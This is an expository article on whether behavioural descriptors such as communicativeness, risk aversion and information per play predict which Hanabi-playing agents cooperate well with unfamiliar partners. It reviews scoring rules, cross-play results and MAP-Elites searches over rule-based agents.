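# Predicting which learned agents will cooperate well from behavioural descriptors such as risk aversion and communicativeness

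## Hanabi and the problem of unfamiliar partners

A behavioural descriptor is a number that summarises one aspect of how an agent behaves, computed from a record of its play. An agent here is any program that chooses actions in a task, whether a programmer wrote its rules or a learning algorithm produced them. People who build cooperating agents often need to know which ones will work well together, and descriptors could let them predict this by measuring each agent once and comparing the numbers. In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) proposed two descriptors for Hanabi, a cooperative card game that has become a standard test for such agents. Communicativeness is how often an agent gives a hint when it could, and risk aversion is how safe the cards it plays appear, given what it knows. Readers need the game's rules to understand the evidence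 about these descriptors.

### The game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, designed by Antoine Bauza. It won the Spiel des Jahres, a leading prize for board games, in 2013. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for each card it adds, so a perfect game scores 25. The game is difficult because players hold their cards facing outwards and can see every hand except their own. Most research uses the two-player game, with five cards in each hand.

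On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. Giving a hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers one token. A played card stays on the table if it is the next card its stack needs; otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. After discarding or playing, the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one more turn.

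A Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, according to *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), the paper that set the game up as a benchmark for learning agents. The team wants to play 25 cards, and fully identifying one usually takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank. A single hint can cover several cards, but there still aren't enough hints to identify every card fully, so eventually somebody has to play one without knowing exactly what it is.

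### Two ways to count the points

Studies differ in how they score a team that loses its last life. Under the published rules, which Baffier, Chiu and colleagues (2016) restate in *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards*, the team scores zero, however many cards it has played. The Hanabi Learning Environment, Bard and colleagues' open-source software, follows that rule, as does later work such as the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). But in the 2019 descriptor paper, Canaan and colleagues let the team keep its points. Members of the same group then used the zero rule in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020), where they named it "strict" scoring and the alternative "lenient".

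The difference can reverse a result. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, scored the same games both ways and got these averages:

| Team | Strict (zero after the last life) | Lenient (points kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two rule-based programs | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| One person, one program | 7.2 | 12.1 |

The mixed teams trail the pairs of programs by 3.5 points under strict scoring but are level or slightly ahead under lenient scoring. The results differ because 57 per cent of the mixed games ended on a third failed play, against 26 per cent of the games between programs. Raw scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the scoring scheme, especially for teams of unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues thought the choice of scheme might matter little for an agent playing with itself, but found that it mattered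 a good deal between strangers, who misread each other and lose lives. The scheme also affects how risk aversion relates to scores, because an agent that gambles on its cards may collect several points before the team loses its third life, and only lenient scoring lets it keep them.

### One hint, two meanings

Suppose the table shows only a red 1 and a blue 1, and a player receives the hint "your leftmost card is a two", an example from Canaan and colleagues. Taken literally, the hint means that the card is one of ten 2s, two in each colour, and only the four red and blue ones would be playable. If the player can see no other 2s, the chance that the card is playable is 4 in 10. Most people would play it anyway, reasoning that their partner, who can see the card, would hardly have used a hint token on it unless it was useful now.

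That extra layer is a convention, a shared understanding that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. Here the convention is that hints point at playable cards, and it turns a 40 per cent gamble into almost a certainty. Suppose the same player is then paired with a partner who uses rank hints to mean "keep this one for later". Two players who shared that convention could also do well. But the hint is worded identically, so the player plays the card and the team loses a life, even though both players know the game and acted sensibly given their own conventions.

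People rely heavily on these meanings. Fukushima and colleagues took 425 two-player games from a public Hanabi site and calculated how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. The average was 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of the cards actually failed. The site's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The gap alone is also not evidence of elaborate agreements, because a partner who merely prefers to hint playable cards produces one too.

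### Playing with a copy, playing with a stranger

A policy is the rule or network that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. An agent's self-play score is its average score when its partner is a copy of itself, and a cross-play score is the average for two different agents together. The order of seats can matter, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both arrangements:

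XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁, π₂) + J(π₂, π₁) ]

Here J(π₁, π₂) is the expected score when policy π₁ plays in the first seat and π₂ in the second. In a table of scores for every pairing, the diagonal entries are self-play scores and the rest are cross-play scores.

Ad hoc cooperation means working with a partner whose strategy the agent did not know or agree on beforehand. In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) borrow an older formulation that measures an agent's average performance when the task and partner are drawn at random from a pool. An agent's ad hoc score therefore depends on which partners are in the pool, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a single number.

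In 2019, Bard and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that agents can do well in self-play but badly in cross-play. They used an actor-critic agent, a common type of reinforcement learner that improves its choices using its own running estimate of how the game will turn out. They trained it several times from scratch, always with copies of itself, and then paired agents from different training runs. The agents scored 20 or more in self-play, but their scores dropped sharply when they were paired with each other, and some got essentially zero with every partner but themselves. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the average for the new teams as 2 or 3 points. A simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random averages 5.1.

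Tables in the paper's appendix, which list how a partner responds to each action, show what went wrong. In one of the trained agents, any colour hint most often leads the partner to discard its fourth card. In another, the colour indicates which card to play. After a red hint the partner plays its fifth card 97 per cent of the time, after yellow or blue its second, and after green or white its fourth. If the first agent is paired with the second, a hint meant to make the partner discard its fourth card makes it play an arbitrary card instead. Three misplays end the game with a score of zero.

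Rainbow, another reinforcement learner in the same paper, instead settles on much the same strategy each time it is trained. When Canaan and colleagues trained five copies separately, the copies scored between 18 and 19.5 with one another, about what each scored when paired with itself. The same agents did very badly with simple rule-based partners, so scoring well with copies trained the same way is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate well with unfamiliar partners.

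That remains true of much stronger agents. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested several recent training methods whose agents score about 24 with independently trained copies. The same agents score between 4 and 6 with a bot that follows the conventions of a community of human players. The researchers also had language models write Hanabi policies as computer programs, with and without a written description of those conventions. The description raised the score with the bot from 14.9 to 20.3 for programs by Claude Fable 5.1, and from 7.4 to 18.5 for programs by GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not make the programs uniformly better players, since GPT-5.6 Sol's scored lower in self-play with it than without. This is strong, direct evidence that the obstacle was unfamiliar conventions rather than a lack of skill. Another method trained a neural network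 partly to imitate such programs, and it scored about 22 with the bot while still scoring 24 with independent copies. Agents can now learn a partner's conventions from a written description, but predicting how well two agents will do without one is a separate problem.

### The price of finding out by playing

The reliable way to learn how well two agents cooperate is to have them play many games, because luck in the deal makes scores vary. In the 2019 descriptor paper, the standard deviation of an agent's self-play score was 2.83 points on average, so the mean over 400 games still has a standard error of about 0.14 points, and more for pairs whose scores vary more.

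The number of pairs also grows with the square of the pool. A pool of n agents has n(n+1)/2 pairs, counting each agent paired with itself. The pool that Canaan and colleagues studied in 2019 had 326 agents, which makes 53,301 pairs, or about 21 million games at 400 games per pair. They ran every ordered pair, so that each agent played in each seat, which took about 43 million games. Their descriptors came from 100 self-play games per agent, or 32,600 for the whole pool. Adding an agent takes 100 more games, instead of 400 with every existing member.

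Rule-based programs play fast enough that running 43 million games is only an inconvenience, but people play much more slowly. *A Cooperative Benchmark* assumes that a casual player takes 30 seconds a move, which makes a game last a little over half an hour. At that rate, 400 games with one person would take about 220 hours.

### The claim

In 2019 Canaan and colleagues divided the ranges of communicativeness and risk aversion into a grid and searched for the best agent in each cell, then repeated the search from scratch. Agents from the same cell but different runs averaged 8.07 points together, against 8.10 in self-play, although they chose the same action in only 58 per cent of game states. They concluded that the two descriptors are "relevant measures of playstyle". A stronger and more interesting interpretation, which is worth testing, is that the descriptors predict which partners an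 agent will cooperate well with, even when their policies differ.

An obvious reason to doubt that these descriptors predict cooperation is that neither records what a hint means. The appendix to *The Hanabi Challenge* covers five two-player agents, two actor-critic and three Rainbow, and adding up its figures shows that all five give hints on 39 or 40 per cent of their turns. The two actor-critic agents, whose colour codes clash, are both at about 40 per cent. (Communicativeness excludes turns without a token, so it may separate them a little more.) The token supply probably pushes any strong agent towards this rate, since every hint after the eighth requires a token regained by discarding a card or finishing a stack. If so, the descriptor varies least among the good players, where a prediction would be most useful. The agents in the 2019 pool, by contrast, all drew on one stock of human-written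 rules and may have been unable to invent codes that clash.

The claim depends on three conditions. An observer must be able to measure the descriptors reliably from the play that would actually be available. The descriptors must also hold up across independent runs, so that a cell of the grid contains the same kind of partner when a new search fills it with new agents. Finally, they must predict a pair's score better than policy similarity does.

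The last question is the hardest test for the descriptors, because policy similarity is also easy to measure. Its main measure is action agreement, the share of a fixed set of game states in which two agents choose the same action, and computing it takes no games between the two. Similarity is also related to the descriptors. Within one run of the 2019 search, neighbouring agents on the grid chose the same action 66 per cent of the time and the most distant ones 7 per cent, so a descriptor could appear predictive only because it tracks similarity. Such a descriptor might still be useful in practice. Measuring action agreement requires putting the same thousands of positions to both partners, which is easy with a program but infeasible with a person, whereas measuring communicativeness requires only a record of games the person has already played.

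## Defining and computing the descriptors

Computing the descriptors requires a game log that lists each turn's action, the hint tokens left when the turn began, and the hints the agent had received about each card it played. For risk aversion, the log must also list the cards the agent could see. In 2020 Canaan and colleagues replaced risk aversion with information per play (IPP), which measures how much the agent knew about the cards it played. Communicativeness, risk aversion and IPP all lie between 0 and 1.

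### Three formulas and one game

Communicativeness = h / t

Here t is the number of the agent's turns that begin with at least one hint token, and h is the number of those turns on which the agent gives a hint. Turns without a token are not counted because the agent could not have hinted.

Risk aversion = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The agent played n cards, and pᵢ is the probability that card i was playable, given every card the agent could see and the literal content of the hints. This calculation ignores any reasoning about why the partner chose a hint.

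IPP = (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / 2n

Each kᵢ is the number of attributes (colour and rank) of card i that the agent knew when it played the card, so kᵢ is 0, 1 or 2.

Suppose an agent takes 22 turns in a short game, and the team has no hint tokens on two of them. On the other 20 turns the agent gives 9 hints, discards 7 cards and plays 4. Its communicativeness is 9/20, or 0.45. These are the four plays:

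| What the agent knew from hints | Chance that the card was playable | Known attributes |
|---|---|---|
| It is red | 3/10 = 0.30 | 1 |
| It is a 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 1 |
| It is a blue 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Nothing | 5/20 = 0.25 | 0 |

The probabilities come from counting cards. When the agent plays the red card, it can see no other red card on the table, in the discard pile or in its partner's hand, so its card could be any of the ten reds. Only a 1 can start the red stack, and three of the ten are 1s.

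When the agent plays the card it knows to be a 1, the red and blue stacks have both started, and the partner holds another red 1. Those are three of the fifteen 1s in the deck. Of the remaining twelve, the nine yellow, green and white ones are playable. The blue 2 is certain to succeed because it goes on top of a blue 1. Before the last play, the agent knows nothing about its hand and cannot see 20 of the 50 cards. Five of those 20 would be playable.

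Risk aversion is therefore (0.30 + 0.75 + 1.00 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.575, and IPP is (1 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 8 = 0.5.

A colour hint also reveals which cards are not that colour, as Jeon and Kim (2023) point out in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*. The count of twelve assumes that the agent drew its 1 after the red hint. If it had already been holding the card, it would know that the card wasn't red, and the chance would rise to 9/11, or 0.82. IPP would stay the same, because ruling out one of five colours doesn't establish which colour the card is.

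### Risk aversion in Hanabi and in economics

In economics, a risk-averse person prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payoff. Inferring this preference requires knowing what else the person could have chosen and what each option was worth. The Hanabi descriptor includes neither the alternatives nor their payoffs. An agent whose only objective is its average score is risk-neutral in the economic sense, but it can still have a high descriptor value because failed plays lose lives and a safer move is often available.

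The difference is clearest at the low end of the scale, where an agent with a risk aversion of 0 plays only cards that are certain to fail, so it takes no risk. Plays with an even chance of success are the most uncertain, and they fall in the middle of the scale.

The descriptor also depends on what happens in the game, so it is not a setting inside the agent. One of the rule-based programs that Jeon and Kim tested plays a card when it calculates at least a 60 per cent chance of success, so its risk aversion cannot fall below 0.6. The exact value, between 0.6 and 1, depends on which cards the program draws and how much its partner tells it about them.

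### Public and private information

An experimenter can compute risk aversion exactly from the full log, which shows both hands, but a partner can't do so during the game because the agent's calculation uses the partner's cards, which the partner can't see. In the invented game, the agent counted twelve possible 1s because it could see a red 1 in the partner's hand. The partner, counting only the cards on the table, would get thirteen, and a probability of 9/13 (0.69) instead of 0.75. Seeing the agent's actual card doesn't help the partner, because the descriptor depends on what the agent had reason to believe.

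Canaan and colleagues replaced risk aversion with IPP because they wanted an agent that could assess its partner during play. Everyone hears every hint, so any player can work out how many attributes of a card its holder knew.

IPP excludes private information only if the measurer defines "known" carefully. Suppose an agent has learned that one of its own cards is a 5 and can see the other four 5s, two of them in its partner's hand. It can deduce the card's colour, but its partner can't tell that it has done so. Fukushima and colleagues, describing the rules of three Hanabi programs, use "known" to mean certain from hints alone, ignoring the visible cards. The same definition would keep private information out of IPP, while still counting a colour as known once hints have ruled out the other four.

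The two descriptors can differ widely for the same play. At the start of a game any 1 is playable, so a card known only to be a 1 contributes 1 to the risk-aversion average but 0.5 to IPP. If an agent plays a card it knows to be the red 5 before the red stack has started, the play contributes 0 to the risk-aversion average and 1 to IPP.

Conventions can make both numbers misleading about a play's true chance of success. Canaan and colleagues give the example of two players who agree that a yellow hint means "play your second card". Suppose one player gives this hint on the first turn, it identifies only the partner's fourth card as yellow, and the hinting player holds no yellow cards or 1s. The partner's second card is then one of 35 unseen cards that aren't yellow, 12 of which are 1s. Its literal chance of being playable is 0.34, and its holder knows neither its colour nor its rank. But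 if both players follow the convention, the play is nearly certain to succeed.

Human players do this routinely. The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, publishes a large system of conventions, and its *Summary / Cheat Sheet* describes a move called the Finesse. Suppose one player hints that a teammate's red 2 is ready to play, although nobody has played the red 1. A third player infers that they must have the red 1. If none of their hinted cards could be the red 1, they play their leftmost unhinted card. That play adds nothing to IPP even though it isn't reckless.

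Canaan and colleagues cite such conventions as a further advantage of IPP, but the advantage is smaller than they suggest. They argue that an agent using conventions could play well with an IPP near 0, whereas low risk aversion would force it to play cards that are very unlikely to be playable. But risk aversion also leaves conventions out, so the yellow hint produces a value of 0.34 whether the second card is a safe play or a blind gamble. Their argument does hold at the very bottom of the scale, where a risk aversion of 0 guarantees that every play fails and an IPP of 0 does not.

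### Behaviour that the numbers omit

Communicativeness does not depend on which hints an agent gives, so an agent that always points out playable cards can have the same value as one that names colours at random. It also does not measure what a hint means to each partner. The two actor-critic agents, for example, use conflicting codes for colour hints.

The communicativeness descriptor can also misrepresent how much an agent communicates. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that Hanabi has no separate channel for messages, so players communicate through the same actions that advance the game. Under the H-Group conventions, a player near the end of the game can discard their second card for no apparent reason to tell a teammate that the teammate's second card is playable. That discard lowers the player's communicativeness score, even though it sends a message. A player with nothing useful to do may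 also use a hint token on a hint that conveys nothing new, which raises the score.

Risk aversion and IPP describe only the cards an agent plays. An agent that plays one fully known card per game has the same IPP as one that plays twelve such cards. None of the three descriptors records which cards an agent discards, although discarding the only 5 of a colour makes a perfect score impossible. Two agents can therefore match on all three descriptors and still be very different partners.

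### Choices the measurer makes

The most important choice is probably which partner the agent plays with during the recording. Canaan and colleagues used self-play, so each agent's descriptors partly reflect its own behaviour as a partner. They mention a hypothetical "timid" agent that never gives a hint until the other player has given one. This agent has a communicativeness of 0 when paired with a copy of itself, but it might hint as often as any other agent when paired with a partner that hints often.

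Risk aversion and IPP depend on the partner in a similar way. If an agent plays any card that passes a fixed threshold, its IPP will move towards 1 with a partner that tells it both attributes of every card. With a partner that gives one well-chosen hint per card, its IPP will be nearer 0.5, even though its rule for playing is the same. Measuring every agent with the same set of partners makes the agents easier to compare, but the values still depend on which partners are in the set. Canaan and colleagues later found that both communicativeness and IPP change with the partner.

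The measurer also has to decide how to combine results from different games. The original definitions average over all played cards, so games with many plays count for more. Suppose an agent plays one fully known card in one game and nine half-known cards in another. Pooling the cards gives an IPP of 0.55, while averaging the two games' scores gives 0.75.

If an agent never plays a card, risk aversion and IPP are undefined, because both formulas divide by zero. Entering a 0 would wrongly group that agent with the agents that play the worst cards. The problem had little effect on the original studies because a pair of agents that never plays a card always scores zero, and the studies left out every part of the grid where the best score was zero. It could easily come up when an observer has seen only a few of a partner's turns. It is safest to record the value as missing and to report the number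 of plays next to every average.

Finally, the measurer may divide each scale into intervals. Canaan and colleagues used a width of 0.05, which gives 20 intervals per descriptor and a grid of 400 cells. They call each cell a niche and the best-scoring agent found in it an elite. A search for varied agents needs some division like this, but predicting scores doesn't. The raw numbers are better for prediction because agents at 0.449 and 0.451 fall in different niches although they behave almost identically.

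### Sampling error at the boundaries

The invented agent's communicativeness of 0.45 is at the bottom of the interval from 0.45 to 0.50. With one fewer hint, its communicativeness would have been 0.40, which would have put it in the niche below.

Longer recordings reduce the problem. If turns were independent, the standard error of communicativeness would be √(c(1 − c)/t), where c is the true value and t is the number of turns with a token. The two-player human games in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* last 65.7 turns on average, or about 33 per player. If 30 of those begin with a token and the true value is about 0.45, one game gives a standard error of 0.09, nearly two intervals. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) notes that repeating a measurement N times divides its standard deviation only by √N. A hundred games, the number Canaan and colleagues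 used, would reduce the error to about 0.009.

Measured communicativeness is accurate enough for most purposes, but it still puts some agents in the wrong interval. An agent whose true communicativeness is 0.455 would be measured below 0.45 about 29 per cent of the time. If agents were spread evenly across an interval, about one in seven would be placed in the wrong one, and the other descriptor adds errors of its own. These figures are rough, because a hint uses up a token and so affects later turns. A measurer can estimate the error better by resampling whole games from the log and seeing how much the descriptor varies.

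Risk aversion and IPP are harder to measure from a short record, because an agent plays far fewer cards than it takes turns. The IPP of 0.5 in the invented game has a standard error of about 0.2, which is the width of four intervals.

A search that keeps the best agent in each niche makes these errors worse, because it favours misplaced agents that outperform the niche's true members. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot. If a sensor wrongly registers a four-legged gait as three-legged, the search puts the faster four-legged walker in the three-legged niche and discards the genuine three-legged walkers.

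The same thing could happen in parts of the Hanabi grid. Among agents with risk aversion between 0.80 and 0.85, the best that Canaan and colleagues found in 2019 scored 15.89 for communicativeness between 0.35 and 0.40, and 19.23 for communicativeness between 0.40 and 0.45. If a strong agent's true communicativeness is 0.405, a slightly low measurement would put it in the weaker niche, where it would probably beat every agent that belongs there. Canaan and colleagues guarded against lucky scores by playing 100 new games with the current elite whenever a new agent challenged it, but they kept the elite in its original niche even if those games would have placed it elsewhere.

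Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, treat an agent's descriptor as a distribution and place the agent by the distribution's expected value. To check a finished grid, they evaluate every elite another 512 times, take the median and build a corrected grid. A Hanabi study could do something similar with little extra computation. Canaan and colleagues played 1,000 more games with each elite after the search to estimate its score better, and they could have recomputed the descriptors from the same games.

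The Hanabi grid is much coarser than some others. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (2023) describes a task with 100 intervals per descriptor and a standard deviation above 0.1 for a single measurement. Most estimates from fewer than 100 samples fall in the wrong cell, because even the average of 100 has an error as wide as the cell. In Hanabi, the estimated error after 100 games is about a fifth of an interval.

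### Choosing a descriptor

Canaan and colleagues chose their descriptors because they were easy to measure and because they believed that agents in different parts of the grid would require different strategies from a partner. Someone who wants to predict cooperation needs a descriptor that meets four criteria:

- An observer can compute it from what the observer actually sees. Communicativeness and IPP pass, but risk aversion fails for a partner in the middle of a game.
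- It stays much the same when the agent's partner changes. Otherwise a value recorded in self-play describes a pairing that will never occur again.
- It affects what the partner should do. An agent that waits until it knows both attributes needs a partner who completes its hints, whereas an agent that acts on one attribute would waste the second hint. If the same partner is best at every value, the descriptor is no help in choosing one.
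- It is not merely a proxy for skill. Strong agents tend to score well with many partners, so a descriptor that only tracks strength could appear to predict compatibility.

Risk aversion nearly fails the last criterion because it is strongly related to skill. Among agents in the 2019 grid with a communicativeness between 0.45 and 0.50, the best score rises from 0.07 in the lowest interval of risk aversion to 20.51 in the interval from 0.80 to 0.85, and stays above 19 in all higher intervals. Communicativeness is much less related to skill. When risk aversion is between 0.80 and 0.85, the best score stays between about 16 and 20.5 at every level of communicativeness from 0.35 upwards. A fair test would therefore compare agents with similar self-play scores and check whether the descriptor still predicts which of them do well together. Some other measures, such as how often an agent makes a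 move that is clearly worse than another available move, are even more closely related to skill.

The relationship between IPP and skill depends on the population. Canaan and colleagues introduced IPP partly to capture how human beginners play only cards they know everything about, while experienced players act on less information. Strong human players fit that pattern. In the two-player games that the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* collected from players who use the H-Group conventions, the average IPP is 0.44 and the average score is 23.1. The best rule-based agents in the 2020 study had an IPP between 0.70 and 0.80 and scored about 20. Canaan and colleagues suspected that agents in their pool with an IPP of 0.5 or less tended to play cards recklessly, whether or not they had information about them. An IPP of 0.44 could therefore belong to an expert with good conventions or to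 a reckless agent, and the two would need very different partners.

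## Producing agents across the whole range, and doing it again

Testing whether descriptors predict cooperation requires agents with widely different descriptor values. Canaan and colleagues searched for them with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best agent in every niche of the descriptor grid, including niches where good play is impossible. Training agents only to score well would not produce such varied agents, because strong Hanabi play takes up a small part of each scale. The researchers ran the search three times in 2019 with risk aversion and communicativeness, and three times in 2020 with IPP and communicativeness.

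If researchers publish a set of test partners, other people can tune an agent to those exact partners, but if they keep the set secret, nobody else can reproduce their results. Generating new partners on every run avoids both problems, as long as the new partners differ from the old ones. Canaan and colleagues therefore repeated the search and compared corresponding agents, the elites of the same niche in different runs, mainly to check that they were different. The same comparison showed that corresponding agents also play well together.

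### Agents made of hand-written rules

Every agent in both pools is an ordered list of human-written rules, not a neural network. Each rule uses the information available to the agent and either returns a legal action or does not apply. The agent takes the action from the first rule that applies. The search determines only which rules an agent has and their order.

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, give an example from an earlier search, which looked for an agent that would do well with a mixed group of partners:

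1. With more than one life left, play the card most likely to be playable, if its chance is above 80 per cent.
2. Do the same if its chance is above 60 per cent.
3. Give a new hint about a playable card in another player's hand.
4. Play a card that is certain to be playable.
5. Discard the card most likely to be useless, if that chance is above 40 per cent.
6. Discard a card with no known attributes.
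7. Discard the oldest card.
8. Give a hint about a useless card.
9. Give a random hint.

The first rule is redundant, because any card that passes it would also pass the second. The order of the other rules affects the descriptors. If the third rule came first, the agent would be more communicative, because it would hint whenever it could point to a playable card. Removing the second rule would make the agent more risk-averse, since it would then play only cards with more than an 80 per cent chance of being playable.

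In the 2019 and 2020 searches, an agent is a list of 15 numbers, each standing for one of 135 rules. That allows about 10³² different lists, though many behave identically because a list can repeat a rule or include one that never takes effect. For example, "discard a random card" does nothing if it comes after "discard the oldest card". Canaan and colleagues chose a length of 15 because their 2018 agents had rarely used more than ten rules.

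### The search, step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave the first full description of MAP-Elites, whose name is short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity algorithms, which look for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few descriptors, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it has found for each combination of descriptor values. Canaan and colleagues used it as follows:

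1. Start with the grid of 400 niches, all empty.
2. Generate a candidate. The first 10,000 are random lists of rules.
3. Have the candidate play 100 two-player games with a copy of itself. These games supply its average score and its two descriptor values, which determine its niche.
4. If the niche is empty, put the candidate there. Otherwise, have the current elite play another 100 games, and keep whichever agent has the higher average.
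5. After the first 10,000, make each new candidate from existing elites. Pick a niche at random and copy its elite. Half the time, combine the copy with another elite, choosing between the two parents' rules at random for each of the 15 positions. The search also replaces each rule with a random one 10 per cent of the time.
6. When the budget runs out, have every surviving elite play 1,000 more games to get its final score.

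Step 4 adds extra games to guard against lucky scores, whereas the original algorithm stores each elite's score and never checks it again. In 2020 the elite and its challenger also played the same deals, which made the comparison fairer.

Step 5 picks niches at random, so weak elites have as many descendants as strong ones. This can be useful, because a poor agent with an unusual style can be an ancestor of a good agent elsewhere on the map. When Mouret and Clune used MAP-Elites to design small neural networks, most elites came from nearby parents, but their earlier ancestry often crossed several distant regions.

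### What the searches found

| Study and run | Candidates | Niches filled | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, run 1 | 1,000,000 | 326 | 20.51 | 8.20 |
| 2019, run 2 | 750,000 | 326 | 20.68 | 8.27 |
| 2019, run 3 | 147,000 | 324 | 20.16 | 7.85 |
| 2020, run 1 | 1,000,000 | 311 | 20.43 | 10.02 |
| 2020, run 2 | 1,000,000 | 311 | 19.99 | 9.99 |
| 2020, run 3 | 1,000,000 | 310 | 20.31 | 10.11 |

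A niche counts as filled if its elite scores above zero, and the averages cover only filled niches. The third run of 2019 had about 15 per cent of the first run's budget, yet it filled almost as many niches and its best score was only 0.35 lower. The best scores are probably slightly too high, because the top result among hundreds of agents is usually a lucky one. When Canaan and colleagues tested the agent that had scored 20.51 over another 20,000 games, it averaged 20.33, still better than the 20.11 their best two-player agent from 2018 averaged in the same test.

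In the published grid for the first 2019 run, all 280 niches with a communicativeness of at least 0.30 contain an agent that scores above zero. All 74 empty niches have a communicativeness below 0.30. The best agents, in the 22 niches that score 19 or more, all have a risk aversion of at least 0.80 and a communicativeness between 0.40 and 0.75.

Hinting too little lowers the score far more than hinting too much. Among agents with a risk aversion between 0.80 and 0.85, the best one that almost always hints when it can (a communicativeness of 0.95 or more) scores 16.29. The best one that hints on 25 to 30 per cent of its opportunities scores 3.03, and below 20 per cent even the best scores zero. Canaan and colleagues attribute the zeros to pairing each agent with a copy of itself. A cautious agent waits for information before it plays a card, and if its partner almost never gives any, it waits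 for the whole game.

Mouret and Clune say a niche may be empty either because no agent could belong there or because the search missed one that could. The Hanabi runs favour the first explanation. All three runs in 2020 left largely the same region empty, where agents rarely hint but play only cards they know a lot about. Each run tried a million candidates, so it seems unlikely that the search missed the same region three times.

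Otherwise, the 2020 landscapes also resembled one another. In every run, the best agents had an IPP between 0.70 and 0.80 and a communicativeness between 0.50 and 0.60. Average scores were about two points higher than in 2019, probably because a low IPP, unlike a very low risk aversion, does not force an agent to play cards that fail.

### Corresponding agents playing together

Each pair of corresponding agents played 1,000 games. In 2019 they averaged 8.07 points together, compared with 8.10 for the same agents in self-play. In 2020 they averaged 10.02 together and 10.04 in self-play. In the 2020 study, agents from runs 1 and 2 scored about 0.05 points less together than the average of their self-play scores, as did agents from runs 1 and 3, while agents from runs 2 and 3 scored about 0.05 points more.

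These differences are small, but they are interesting because some pairs of agents from the pool play together better than others. When Canaan and colleagues paired every agent in the first 2019 run with every other, the average score was 6.64, well below the self-play average of 8.20. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in skill. A random pair often combines a strong agent with a weak one, and if the weaker partner holds the team back, such pairs will score badly even when their styles are compatible. Corresponding agents are usually about equally good, because they are the best that two similar searches could find for the same niche.

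Corresponding agents have very different lists of rules, differing on average at 14.24 of the 15 positions in 2019 and 14.26 in 2020. Two random lists would differ at 14.89, so the lists overlap only slightly more than chance. Neighbouring agents within a single run differ at 9.78 positions, presumably because many of them share ancestors. The runs therefore seem to have reached the same niches independently.

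However, comparing lists position by position can make similar agents look very different. Dropping the last rule from an agent's list and adding a rule that never applies at the front moves every other rule down one place. The two lists will then usually differ at nearly every position, but the agents will behave identically as long as the dropped rule was never used. Different rules can also be equivalent. The appendix to the 2018 paper describes 37 types of rule, and in two cases defines one rule as the same as another. Corresponding agents chose the same action in only 58 per cent of game states in 2019 and 62 per cent in 2020, which is better evidence of a real difference.

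### Three meanings of "reproducible"

It is tempting to summarise these results by saying that the descriptors are reproducible, but that could mean three different things:

- The landscape recurs. A new search finds agents of about the same quality in the same niches.
- Corresponding agents cooperate. An agent from one run plays about as well with its counterpart from another run as it does with a copy of itself.
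- Descriptor values repeat. Training a new agent by the same method, without steering it towards any niche, produces about the same communicativeness and risk aversion as before.

There is good evidence that the landscape recurs, at least in outline. The number of filled niches varies by no more than two between runs of the same study, and the 2020 grids look much alike. But this recurrence mainly shows that the search works. Mouret and Clune found the same consistency in their neural-network task, where one of their earlier algorithms needed 30 merged runs to match the picture from a single run of MAP-Elites. A descriptor with no bearing on cooperation could produce an equally stable landscape, because the landscape records only how well agents play with themselves.

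How well corresponding agents from different runs cooperate is a more direct test of the claim, because these agents did not evolve together. If the runs had produced incompatible styles within each niche, cross-play scores would have been lower.

Neither study tests whether descriptor values repeat from one training run to the next, because MAP-Elites fills the niches by design. Every run of the 2019 search contains an agent with a communicativeness between 0.45 and 0.50 because the algorithm reserves a niche for that range. Every run would contain one even if ordinary training produced a different communicativeness each time.

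The closest thing to evidence is the position of the best agent, which the algorithm does not fix. In 2020 it moved by at most one interval on either scale. But three runs with the same rules are a small sample, and the top agents' scores are nearly equal. In the first 2019 run, the best elite scored 20.51 and three of its neighbours scored between 20.35 and 20.49, so chance could easily have changed which one ranked first. A proper test would train many agents for score alone and then measure each one's behaviour, as researchers can do with reinforcement learners by changing the random seed.

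### A shared library of conventions

The most serious limit on the corresponding-agents result is that all the runs used the same library of rules, into which people had already written conventions. PlayJustHinted, a rule from 2018, makes an agent play a card that its partner has just hinted at, assuming the hint meant "play this". Other rules choose the hint that identifies a playable card least ambiguously, so they suit a partner that uses PlayJustHinted. The library also includes parts of the Finesse, which the programmers took from a discussion forum for human players.

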